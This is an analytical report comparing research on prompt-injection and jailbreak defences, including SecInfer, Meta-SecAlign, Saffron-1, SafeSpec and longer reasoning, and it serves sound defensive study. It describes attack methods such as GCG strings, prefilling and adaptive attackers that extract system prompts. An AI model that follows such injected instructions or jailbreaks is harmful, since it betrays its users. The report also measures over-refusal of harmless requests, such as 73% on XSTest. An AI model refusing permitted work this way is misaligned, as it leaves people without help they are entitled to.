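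The chain-of-thought scores on clean exam questions look wrong. Choosing letters at random would give 25%, but the model scored 14% on MMLU and 4% on GPQA. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read some answers, since it accepts an answer only if it finds exactly one option letter marked in the required way. Liu and colleagues also capped Llama's output at 150 tokens, while the prompt allowed almost 150 words, which usually take more than 150 tokens. The model may often have reached the cap before it gave a letter. Classifying news articles takes less reasoning, which would explain the normal score on AG News.

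The cap doesn't explain everything, because SecInfer included the same prompt among its five and still scored 29% on GPQA. If the cap had ruined answers to all five prompts equally often, SecInfer would have scored only about 15%. Perhaps the other four prompts produced shorter answers.

Unreadable answers may have lowered the attack success rate (ASR) as well as the accuracy, which makes the chain-of-thought figures on MMLU and GPQA unreliable. On the open tasks, which don't need a marked letter, the single answer still had a lower ASR than the vote, at 17–25% compared with 34–45%.

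Best-of-N's measured ASR of 6% on SQuAD_v2 is surprisingly low. The undefended model gave the attacker's answer 85% of the time. If best-of-N had drawn five samples of the same kind, all five would have followed the attack at least 44% of the time (0.85<sup>5</sup>), and even a perfect selector would have failed in those cases. The samples must therefore have differed from the undefended answers, perhaps because the model was prompted to reason. That difference, rather than the reward model (an OpenAssistant model from 2023), probably explains some of the low ASR.

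### Which parts of SecInfer help

Liu and colleagues also compared selectors within SecInfer, which is a fairer test because all of them choose from samples drawn in the same way. They tested only one pairing, SQuAD_v2 questions with an injected sentiment task. The alternatives were a random choice, the largest group of similar answers, a reward model with or without grouping, and two simpler ways of using the judge. Most selectors did about equally well on clean inputs, but the full method had the highest UA and the lowest ASR under attack.

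One of the simpler versions shows the judge every sample instead of one from each group, which makes its input much longer. The other shows only the final answers, without the reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that this hides useful evidence, because a model that has followed an injected instruction often mentions the change of task in its reasoning.

Combining varied prompts with random sampling worked better than using either alone. As N grew, ASR fell to zero faster than UA rose, and both had levelled off by about five samples. The judge can block an attack just by avoiding the attacker's answer, even if it rejects every sample, but it needs a good sample to return the right answer.

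The choice of judge affects usefulness more than ASR. The undefended model scored 68% on clean SQuAD_v2 questions.

| Judge | U | UA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 45% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 71% | 0% |

With Llama as the judge, SecInfer lowered accuracy on clean questions by 15 percentage points. Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, did far better in that role, so developers should test several judges on clean inputs before choosing one.

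### Meta-SecAlign and other rivals

A developer can also train the model to ignore injected instructions. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) does this by putting untrusted data in a separate type of message and training the model on simulated injections. For each injection, the training rewards answering the user's request over answering the injected one. The undefended model writes both answers, so the training doesn't push it towards another model's style.

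When the injection always came last in the training examples, the model learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's. A 70-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 15.5% of the jobs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs for agents. When Chen and colleagues placed about half of the injections at the start of the data, the figure rose to 84.5%.

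Liu and colleagues compared SecInfer with Meta-SecAlign and with a pair of tools, DataSentinel and PromptLocate, that detect injected text and remove it. The optimised attack is GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of tokens. The figures are again averages over the six tasks on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Combined Attack: UA, ASR | GCG: UA, ASR | Seconds per input |
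|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 56%, 0% | 3%, 47% | 0.075 |
| DataSentinel and PromptLocate | 52%, 0.2% | 38%, 3% | 0.157 |
| SecInfer | 54%, 0% | 41%, 1% | 0.612 |
| SecInfer with Meta-SecAlign | not tested | 55%, 0% | not reported |

Meta-SecAlign matched SecInfer under the Combined Attack and took no longer than the undefended model, but it failed about half the time under GCG. SecInfer blocked nearly all of the GCG attacks but still gave far fewer right answers than on clean inputs. On SQuAD_v2, for example, the share of right answers fell from 72% to 34%. Using the Meta-SecAlign model to generate SecInfer's samples reversed most of that drop.

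The two detection tools performed almost as well as SecInfer and took about a quarter as long, though the attack succeeded 10% of the time on news articles. Several members of the SecInfer team also developed those tools. SecInfer's running time falls to 0.221 seconds with five processors working in parallel, but each request then needs all five.

Chen and colleagues report a GCG success rate of 20.7% against their own 8-billion-parameter model, lower than the 47% Liu and colleagues measured. The tests used different tasks and perhaps different assumptions about the software around the model. Liu and colleagues' attack strings include control markers that separate messages in Llama's input. Chen and colleagues assume that a well-written software library prevents untrusted text from passing as a real marker. Developers who rely on Meta-SecAlign should check that their own library does this.

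### Attackers who know the defence

Liu and colleagues designed six attacks against SecInfer itself. The table orders them roughly by what the attacker knows or controls. Average U without an attack is 58%.

| What the attacker knows or controls | Average UA | Highest ASR on any task |
|---|---|---|
| That the model reasons before answering | 49% | 0% |
| That a judge chooses among the answers | 48% | 0% |
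| The weights of the model and the judge | 45% | 3% |
| The model's weights, but not SecInfer's system prompts | 34% | 3% |
| The model's weights and SecInfer's system prompts | 6% | 6% |
| The model's weights and all of the data, but not the system prompts | 1% | 5% |

These attackers rarely got the answer they wanted, but some prevented the user from getting a right one. An attacker who controls all of the data can remove whatever the model needs to answer, and no defence can restore it. The attacker who knows the system prompts is more worrying, because he cut UA to 6% without replacing the data. Someone who only wants to stop a service from summarising a critical article would count that as a success.

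Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts secret, but they print all five in their paper. Anyone who runs SecInfer as published should therefore expect the 6% figure against a determined attacker who has the model's weights. Developers could write new prompts, though the attacker might guess or extract them. When the attacker in the test didn't have the real prompts, substitutes written in a similar style still reduced UA to 34%.

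The tests leave out some stronger attackers. None of the six attackers both knew the prompts and targeted the judge. The optimised attacks all used GCG or related gradient methods, and none used a second language model that learns from failed attempts. On the tasks with fixed options, the attackers aimed for answers that the filter always discards. An attacker who knew about the filter would aim for the letter of a wrong option instead.

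### When the attacker's answer fits the user's question

SecInfer gives much less protection when the user and the attacker want different answers to the same kind of task. When both wanted a sentiment label, SecInfer reduced ASR only from 90% to 79%. When both wanted a summary, the attacker's score fell from 38% to 28%.

SecInfer selects answers that fit the user's request, and a false answer can fit it too. If the user asks whether a review is positive or negative, "negative" is a valid option even when an attacker has caused it. The filter keeps it, and if most samples are "negative", the vote selects it. A judge that isn't given the review can't detect that the answer is wrong.

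Many realistic attacks are of this kind. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an attacker manipulates a shopping site's review summary so that it describes a product as useless. The output is still a review summary, so SecInfer might let it through. SecInfer is better suited to stopping obvious changes of task, such as a summary that turns into an advertisement for another website.

Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need an instruction. A reviewer can add a few negative sentences to a favourable review until the model calls it negative. Such cases are hard for any defence, because the model is supposed to take those sentences into account.

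When the attacker does use an instruction, training can help. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, looked at 481 agent tasks where the injected instruction was close in meaning to the user's request. In one, the user wanted a medical diagnosis and the injected text asked for a plausible but wrong one. The attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time on the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 55.1% after Meta-SecAlign training, and 12.3% after training with their new method. A model trained to ignore instructions in data can reject the medical attack without knowing the right diagnosis.

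### Agents

For agents, SecInfer draws five candidate actions at every step and has the judge choose one. An agent that needs twelve steps therefore generates 60 candidate actions.

On InjecAgent, which tests whether injected text can trigger harmful actions or data theft, SecInfer cut the attack success rate from 37–40% to 0–2%. When the injected text was worded more forcefully, the rate fell from 61–68% to 1–2%. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent finishes the user's task.

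On AgentDojo, which does measure usefulness, SecInfer cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 21% to 2%. Utility went from 40% to 39% without an attack and from 34% to 36% under attack. These results come from only two injected tasks, and the Qwen3-8B agent completed fewer than half of its user tasks even without an attack. The attack also used fixed text that was not adapted to SecInfer.

Tests with fixed attacks can greatly underestimate the risk. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests on AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign reduced the ASR of a fixed attack on Qwen3.6-27B from 26.9% to 2.2%, which looks similar to SecInfer's result. They then let another language model try up to 800 injections on each of 80 cases and learn from the results. At least one injection worked in 78.8% of the cases, compared with 81.3% for the undefended model. SecInfer needs the same kind of test before anyone relies on its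 2% result.

### Tests by other teams and on newer models

The same paper tested Meta-SecAlign on text tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. At least one of six fixed attacks worked on 1.8% of inputs, but three adaptive attacks succeeded on 85–95%. Two of the adaptive attacks allowed 800 attempts per input, while the third used a separately trained attacking model and needed only ten. Sizhe Chen is the lead author of both the Meta-SecAlign and SecPO papers, so this isn't a fully independent test, though he had little reason to exaggerate his earlier method's weakness.

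The new method, SecPO, trains the model on much stronger attacks. For each example, another model searches through 240 injections and keeps the one that works best. SecPO also changes the training objective. Meta-SecAlign penalises the model being trained for moving away from the undefended model's behaviour on attacked inputs, while SecPO penalises it for moving away from the undefended model's behaviour on the clean version of the same input. These changes reduced the three adaptive attack success rates to 7–12%, with little change in performance on ordinary tasks.

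The training took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 processor-hours. SecInfer takes about half a second more per input than the undefended model, so it would use the same processor time after roughly two million inputs. This estimate ignores differences between the processors and the computation used by the outside models that generated and scored the attacks. For a busy service that can retrain its model, training may therefore take less processor time overall. Developers who can't change the weights can still use SecInfer, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the two approaches can work together.

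*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) reports an outside test of Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3 8B. Averaged over several kinds of prompt injection, Meta-SecAlign stopped 85.7% of attacks, compared with 20.2% for the undefended model and 94.1% for the paper's own training method.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested a different kind of voting. Their system draws three to five responses, labels each one safe or harmful, and follows the majority, refusing if there is a tie. Voting on safety labels avoids having to compare the wording of free text, but it requires a way to label the responses. The study compared this method with four other defences on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 74 attack prompts entered as the user's own text. By this report's definitions, most of these prompts are jailbreaks rather than prompt injections,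 although the paper's title names both.

Voting did better than screening the input for suspicious phrases, but worse than having a second model check a single response. For two of the smallest models, Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, about 13–15% of attacks got past the vote. The checker reduced DeepSeek's rate to zero. It also takes less compute than voting, because it needs only one response and one check.

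Jaiswal and colleagues also conclude that defences of this kind can substantially reduce vulnerability, though they saw only limited improvement from screening the input. Their experiment can't establish either point because they tested the undefended models on one set of prompts and the defended models on a longer, more difficult set. The results only allow comparisons between defences. Each percentage is also based on only 74 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance.

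Liu and colleagues, who last revised their paper in November 2025, tested SecInfer on models that companies have since replaced. Newer models have improved unevenly. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that fixed attacks succeeded on only 0.2% of AgentDojo cases with GPT-5 and 2.3% with Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a benchmark of ordinary text tasks, at least one of six fixed attacks worked in 52.6% of cases with GPT-5 and 74.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. Models that resisted simple attacks on agents therefore remained vulnerable on the kind of text tasks that SecInfer addresses.

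Persistent attackers also succeed against newer models. Deep and colleagues tested their adaptive attacker against GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the default safety settings on. All three models revealed every secret in their instructions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini within ten rounds. The tests covered the models' own defences, without voting or best-of-N, so they show only that the newer models still need outside protection.

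Results from one agent system also transfer poorly to another, even with the same model. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that when testers took attacks that had worked on agents and repeated them with different software around the models, only 102 of 456 (22%) still worked. The most vulnerable models in one system weren't always the most vulnerable in the other, so developers need to test a defence in the software they will use.

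## Best-of-N compared with tree search on jailbreaks

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with tree search on jailbreaks at equal computation, and best-of-N did better. It did so even though tree search can abandon a harmful answer after a few words, while best-of-N has to finish every sample before scoring it.

Qiu and colleagues left out voting because answers to harmful requests are open-ended, with no common form that would let matching answers be counted. Tree search for maths often relies on a vote among the answers it finds, so it can't use that step here either. A system could vote on safety labels instead, as Jaiswal and colleagues did, but Qiu and colleagues didn't try this.

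### What each search pays for scoring

At each step, a beam search tries K next tokens for each of its w unfinished answers, scores all wK results and keeps the best w. An answer of T tokens therefore takes about TwK scores. With w = 4, K = 4 and T = 32, that is 512 scores, whereas best-of-32 needs 32, one per finished answer.

In Monte Carlo tree search, suppose branch i has an average score of q<sub>i</sub> after n<sub>i</sub> visits, and the search has made n visits in total. A common rule extends the branch with the highest value of

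$$q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where c sets how much the search favours unfamiliar branches. With c = 1, a branch that averages 0.6 over eight visits gets 1.14, and one that averages 0.5 over two visits gets 1.57, so the search tries the second. Before scoring the branch, it may write a few more tokens to see where it leads, which is called lookahead. Every visit needs a new score.

An ordinary process reward model scores one piece of text per call, so comparing K possible tokens takes K calls. Even a small scorer can then need a lot of compute. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model writes the answers and a 1-billion-parameter model scores them, processing 100 tokens from scratch on each call. The 512 calls take about 102 trillion floating-point operations (TFLOP), while writing the 128 tokens in the four beams takes about 2 TFLOP. If the scorer could store its computations for the earlier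 tokens and process only the newest one, the scoring would take about 1 TFLOP. The extra compute needed for tree search therefore depends heavily on how well the software reuses earlier computations.

Developers can also score less often. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a search that scores every candidate token and a beam search that works in chunks of several tokens. *TreeBoN* (2024) mentions a method that scores only segments with a complete meaning. Longer segments need fewer calls to the scorer and give it more text to judge, but the model writes more before each check.

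### Four methods at equal computation

Qiu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with prefilling, a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, so the model continues from text that already seems to comply. The attack needs an interface that lets users start the model's reply. Qiu and colleagues prefilled ten tokens and let the model add at most 32.

Qiu and colleagues compared best-of-N with two existing tree searches, Rebase (a beam search) and DeAL (a Monte Carlo search), and with their own method, Saffron-1. They adjusted every method to use about as much computation as best-of-32. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, scored the text for best-of-N and the two existing tree searches. The table shows each method's attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests.

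| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Ai2 Refusals has 200 requests, and the rates in the other column fit a set of 330. On the larger set, beam search let through 58 more attacks than best-of-N, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The two tree searches differ by only 12 requests on one set and four on the other, so their ranking is uncertain. *TreeBoN* describes DeAL as a heuristic-guided search, and DeAL's result may not apply to other versions of Monte Carlo tree search.

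Best-of-N beat the older methods, but its 58% rate of harmful responses on HEx-PHI was far higher than a perfect selector would produce if samples were independent. If each sample had an independent 89.7% chance of being harmful, all 32 would be harmful only 3% of the time. Either some requests produced almost only harmful samples, or the scorer often chose a harmful sample when a safe one was available. Counting the safe samples for each request would show which happened, but Qiu and colleagues report only the final rate.

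They attribute the weakness of tree search to the compute needed for scoring, but inaccurate scores may also contribute. Llama Guard classifies responses, and the first few words of a response may not show whether the model will comply or refuse. An inaccurate early score can make tree search discard a branch that would have led to a refusal, while best-of-N keeps all its samples until the end.

Results on other tasks suggest that tree search can sometimes beat best-of-N. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, reports that beam search does better on small compute budgets and harder questions, while best-of-N scales better on easier ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which complex tree search improved on simple ranking only when the reward model was at least 90% accurate. *When LLM Meets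 Tree Search* (2026) notes that more search can lower accuracy when the scorer is inaccurate.

*STAIR* (2025) used a process reward model trained for safe and helpful reasoning. With this model, both best-of-N and beam search improved the safety score on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, by 0.06. They also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by more than three percentage points. But *STAIR* matches the methods by number of candidates, treating best-of-8 as equal to a beam of two answers with four successors each, so the comparison doesn't count the extra scoring in beam search. Beam search with a suitable scorer can therefore help on harmful requests, but these results don't establish that it is worth the extra compute.

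### How Saffron-1 makes scoring cheaper

Saffron-1 is a beam search with a different kind of scorer, which Qiu and colleagues call a multifurcation reward model. The scorer reads an unfinished answer once and predicts a safety score for every possible next token. A language model already produces one number per vocabulary token, so adapting one for this task takes only a small design change. In the earlier example, this scorer reduces the number of scoring calls from 512 to 128.

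Qiu and colleagues made this scorer by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 1B on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations. The original Llama Guard scored the text after each token, which gave them about four million scores. If s<sub>&lt;j</sub> is the text before token s<sub>j</sub>, M is the new scorer and R is Llama Guard's score, training minimises

$$\big(M(s_{<j})_{s_j} - R(s_{<j}s_j)\big)^2$$

Each training example therefore corrects only the prediction for the token that actually came next. Scoring all the plausible alternatives would have required many more calls to Llama Guard. Most of the new scorer's predictions were within one point of Llama Guard's scores, on a scale from −10 to +10.

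Tokens that never appear in the training conversations, including some from other languages, get no such correction. Their predicted scores are unreliable, so a search for the highest score could easily pick one of them. Saffron-1 gives these tokens a score of minus infinity so that it never uses them. A developer serving users in several languages would need training text in each, or the search might be unable to produce a normal answer. The scorer also works only with models that divide text into the same tokens as it does.

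The last change is a shared cache. A model normally stores its intermediate results for the tokens it has read, so it doesn't recompute them for each new token. Saffron-1 arranges these results as a tree, and branches with the same beginning share one copy. Two answers of 21 tokens that differ only in the last token take 22 tokens of processing instead of 42. Qiu and colleagues report that Saffron-1 still beat best-of-N when best-of-N used the same cache. They don't mention a similar test for the two older tree searches, which have many more shared beginnings and could gain more from the cache.

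The success rate fell as Qiu and colleagues widened the beam on HEx-PHI.

| Answers kept in the beam | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% |
| 1 | 82.7% |
| 2 | 74.2% |
| 4 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 55.8% |
| 16 | 49.7% |
| 32 | 38.2% |
| 64 | 33.6% |

Doubling the width lowered the attack success rate by about eight percentage points on average, and the last doubling lowered it least. A third of the attacks still succeeded at a width of 64, which would be a poor result for a defence used alone. However, prefilling is a strong attack, and Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which it succeeded every time against Claude 3 and 3.5.

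### The effect of choosing token by token

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample from the model. Saffron-1 has no such limit because it selects again at every step. It considers the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 80%, and ranks them only by predicted safety. If it chose a token with a 10% probability at each of ten steps, it would produce a phrase that the model would sample about once in ten billion attempts.

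This lets the search reach a refusal that hundreds of complete samples might miss, but it also gives errors in the scorer more chances to affect the text. Qiu and colleagues present six examples as evidence that the search preserves text quality. They correctly note that the answers vary more than those of DeepAlign, a model trained against prefilling, which begins about 77% of its continuations with the same phrase. But one of Saffron-1's refusals describes the model as "a professional ethics enthusiast" and another as "a human rights advocate". This odd wording could come from choosing tokens by their safety score, and six examples are too few to tell how common it is.

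Other methods keep the model's own preferences in the score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which the chance of choosing token y is proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,e^{w\,r(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the model's probability for the token, r(y) is the reward with that token added, and w sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose a token that starts a refusal has a probability of 5%, the only other token has 95%, and the refusal token's reward is four points higher. The chance of refusing rises to 74% with w = 1, but only to 28% with w = 0.5. The paper's contribution is a way to calculate the balance between helpfulness and safety within the reward, which developers otherwise set by hand.

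### Does more exploration waste computation?

Qiu and colleagues make a further claim, that exploring more branches makes tree search less efficient. They measure efficiency as

$$\text{ScalEff} = \frac{\ln(L/C)}{ASR}$$

where C is the computation used, in TFLOP, and L is an upper limit that they choose. They set L to 500 for beam search and 100 for Monte Carlo search. The last column below repeats the calculation with a limit of 5,000 for both.

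| Search | TFLOP | ASR | ScalEff, original limit | ScalEff, limit of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, two children per answer | 122 | 78.1% | 1.80 | 4.75 |
| Beam, four children per answer | 320 | 56.2% | 0.80 | 4.89 |
| Monte Carlo, no lookahead | 81 | 90.6% | 0.24 | 4.55 |
| Monte Carlo, two steps of lookahead | 87 | 87.5% | 0.16 | 4.63 |

With the higher limit, more exploration becomes more efficient in both searches. The ranking changes at a limit of about 700 for Monte Carlo search and 3,800 for beam search. The formula implicitly assumes that ASR falls linearly with the logarithm of computation and reaches zero at L. The experiment doesn't show that this happens at 500 or 100 TFLOP, so the table can't support the claim.

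The test was also small. Qiu and colleagues used a tenth of HEx-PHI for it, and all four rates are consistent with a sample of 32 requests. At that sample size, the Monte Carlo search let through 29 attacks without lookahead and 28 with it.

Their plots of ASR against computation don't depend on L. At about 90 TFLOP, best-of-N had an ASR of around 50%, beam search 70% and Monte Carlo search 80%. To lower the ASR to about 40%, Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP and the strongest older method about 190. The plots use the same small subset, where each request changes a rate by three points, but the methods rank in the same order as in the larger test. In this setting, best-of-N made better use of computation than tree search, whether or not further exploration would eventually have helped.

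### Who judged the attacks

Qiu and colleagues write that researchers typically use a separate model to judge whether an output is safe, but neither their main text nor their appendix names the model they used to count successful attacks. If they used Llama Guard 3 1B, their count would have missed any harmful answer that it misclassified as safe. This would probably have improved Saffron-1's measured results the most, because Saffron-1 optimises an imitation of Llama Guard's score at every token.

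*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) shows one way to check a scorer. A model wrote 20 responses to each of 500 jailbreak prompts, the larger Llama Guard 3 8B scored them, and GPT-4 then judged what share of the responses in each score range were safe. A similar check on Saffron-1's final answers would show whether its advantage holds under a different judge.

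Thirty-two tokens is about 25 English words, so the test can also miss answers that start with a warning but give harmful instructions in the next paragraph. Qiu and colleagues made Saffron-1 write at least 16 tokens, a rule they don't mention for the other methods. The rule stops the search from earning a safe score by ending the answer at once, so it may have made Saffron-1's task harder. The prefilled openings were fixed, and no attacker tried to mislead the scorer.

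Qiu and colleagues report no test on harmless requests, so a search that refused every request would have scored perfectly in their comparison.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Tests that use only ordinary questions can miss wrongful refusals of harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. Two defences that add safety text to the prompt, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, their refusal rates were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's. For example, a cautious system might wrongly refuse a question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

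*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error in a method that combines partial scoring with repeated sampling. A small model drafts the answer in segments and a large one checks their quality, a technique that normally saves time. After each segment, a small added network uses the large model's internal state to estimate a safety score for the text. If the score falls below a threshold, the system deletes the segment, inserts a reminder to check for harm, draws 20 new continuations, and keeps the one with the highest score.

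This amounts to best-of-20 on a single segment, used only after an alarm. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B with a 1.7-billion-parameter drafting model. The first column averages results across seven published jailbreak methods.

| Defence | Attack success rate | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 1% |
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 8% |
| SafeDecoding | 32% | 20% |
| SecDecoding | 22% | 42% |
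| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% |
| SafeSpec, one new continuation | 27% | 8% |
| SafeSpec, no reminder | 44% | 6% |
| SafeSpec, stops at the first alarm | 1% | 73% |

The reminder blocked more attacks than the extra samples did. With the reminder and one continuation, 27% of attacks succeeded, compared with 44% with 20 continuations and no reminder. A jailbreak can make safe continuations so rare that sampling often fails to find one, and the reminder makes them more common before sampling starts.

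Stopping at the first alarm almost eliminated successful attacks, but the system then refused nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests. Checking an answer many times makes a false alarm more likely. If a scorer wrongly flagged 5% of harmless segments, independently of each other, it would flag at least one segment in 64% of harmless answers with 20 segments. SafeSpec lets the model try to continue safely after an alarm, which reduces refusals to 10%, still ten times the rate without a defense.

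The ranking of the older defences depended on the model. On a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SafeDecoding cut the average ASR from 51% to 9% and refused 16% of the XSTest requests. SafeSpec cut the ASR to 7% and refused 12%. SecDecoding, the strongest older defence on Qwen3-32B, gave no protection on the DeepSeek model, with an ASR of 53%.

SafeSpec answered ordinary maths and science questions about twice as fast as Qwen3-32B alone. The speedup comes from the drafting technique, which was slightly faster without the safety checks. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 58% to 52% with SafeSpec and to 53% with drafting alone. The speed figures don't cover jailbreak attempts, where each alarm triggers 20 new continuations.

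Xu and colleagues didn't give the defences equal computation or compare SafeSpec with best-of-N on complete answers, so their results don't show which of the two works better with the same amount of computation. All seven attacks also predate SafeSpec. An attacker who knew about the safety network could look for harmful text that it scores as safe, and drawing more continuations would give the system more chances to select that text.

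## Spending the compute on longer reasoning instead

Voting and best-of-N choose among answers without changing how often the model produces each one. Longer reasoning can change those frequencies. In the earlier example, an injected instruction made 64% of samples wrong, and a vote of five raised the error rate to 75%. If longer reasoning cut the share of wrong samples to 30%, a vote of five would instead lower the error rate, to 16%.

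### How to make a model reason for longer

Users of a commercial reasoning model can often choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high, but the length of the reasoning still varies between inputs. Anyone who runs an open model can control the length directly with budget forcing, which inserts or blocks the marker that ends the reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used budget forcing to hold each chain of reasoning to a set number of tokens, and added "Final Answer:" after the marker so that the model would respond at once.

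Budget forcing makes exact comparisons possible but can distort them, either by cutting off the model's reasoning when the budget is small or by making the model continue after it has finished when the budget is large.

### Why reasoning might help

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes a chain of reasoning from one of OpenAI's models under attack. The model had to calculate 66 × 53 and ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker had put similar problems, each answered with 42. In its reasoning, the model noted the pattern and considered following it. It then recognized that the pattern was inside the block it had to ignore, and worked out the right answer, 3,498.

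A model that answers immediately has to decide which text to trust, and do the multiplication, before it writes its first token. A reasoning model can write down that a passage is untrusted and use that note when generating every later token. But the attacker's text stays in the input throughout, and a wrong early note, such as "the user wants 42", could cause errors in the rest of the reasoning. The written steps may also not reflect how the model reached its answer.

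Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell data from instructions.
2. A specification exists that sets out what is allowed and which instructions take priority.
3. The model knows the specification.
4. The model can apply the specification to particular cases, including cases unlike its training data.

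They present evidence that reasoning helps with the fourth condition, and say that their work doesn't address the first three. Most of their tests met those three conditions in advance, for example by marking the untrusted text and telling the model to ignore it. A real web page has no such markers unless the developer adds them. Failing the first condition can have severe effects. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that attack success rose from 9% to 90% as models increasingly mistook an attacker's text for their own reasoning.

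### OpenAI's tests on o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. For the last task below, they used a version of o1 that accepts images. They gave the models no special training against these attacks. In most tests they varied both the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources.

| Task | What the attacker wants | Attacker's resources | Effect of more reasoning |
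|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and harder maths | 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7 | Length of a list of misleading examples, or up to 25 attempts by an attacking model | ASR falls towards zero |
| Questions about a web page | The word "COMPROMISED" | Number of instructions injected into the page | ASR falls to zero in most settings |
| Clear rules from OpenAI's specification | A broken rule | As for maths | ASR falls |
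| Harmful requests, freely reworded | Harmful information | Up to 25 attempts by an attacking model | Little or no fall |
| Altered photographs | A wrong label | Fixed | ASR falls but stays well above zero |

On the maths tasks, a longer list of misleading examples raised the attack success rate (ASR), but for any fixed length, enough reasoning brought it close to zero. The ASR didn't always fall steadily. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, probably because the model couldn't do the extra calculation. With somewhat more reasoning, the ASR rose before it fell, so a developer who tried only a small increase might conclude that reasoning makes attacks more likely to succeed.

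The strongest attacks used the model's weights to optimise numerical inputs that ordinary users can't enter. More reasoning helped against these attacks on nearly every task, but an attacker with enough such inputs still did well at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

The tests with an attacking model may exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues plot the attacker's success against the defender's total computation over a run, which ends at the first success or after 25 attempts. Runs in which the attack keeps failing contain more attempts, so they may use more computation even if longer reasoning has no effect. The tests with fixed attacks avoid this problem.

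### Requests without a clear right answer

Against 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 harmful requests, more reasoning almost always improved the worst tenth of responses. But an attacking model that could freely reword each request succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring. The attacking model often removed the harmful intent from a request, so a helpful answer no longer broke OpenAI's policy. But the scorer still compared the answer with the original request. In a related test, the scorer counted a historical overview of plagiarism as a successful attack, though the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

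Such errors would keep the measured ASR above zero even if reasoning prevented every real violation. The explanation is plausible, but it came from reading samples after the results were known. Human graders would have to rescore the answers at every level of reasoning to confirm it.

Longer reasoning can also fail on tasks with a clear right answer. *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, a later analysis by McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), reports that the model still mislabeled 39% of a set of deliberately altered photographs at the highest level of reasoning shown, even though each photograph had one correct label.

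Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people attack o1-preview on four subjects, such as self-harm and extremism. The attackers didn't know which of five reasoning levels they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried them at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
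| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

These averages correspond to a success rate of about 9% per attempt at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. Expert judges decided whether each answer broke a real policy, so this is better evidence on jailbreaks than the automated test. It suggests that more reasoning helps, but a persistent attacker would need only about twice as many attempts.

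The second row is harder to interpret because each level was tested on a different set of 80 prompts. The prompts used at the lowest level had all succeeded against a model with more reasoning, so they may have been stronger than those used at the highest level. That difference could explain some of the drop from 36% to 19%.

### When a long chain is a bad sign

Zaremba and colleagues found that higher reasoning levels lowered the average ASR. At every level except the lowest, however, the ASR was higher among the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than among cases with a median amount. They think the model got stuck in unproductive loops in those long cases. Difficult inputs could also have caused both the long reasoning and the failures, but under either explanation, developers can't assume that long reasoning means a careful answer.

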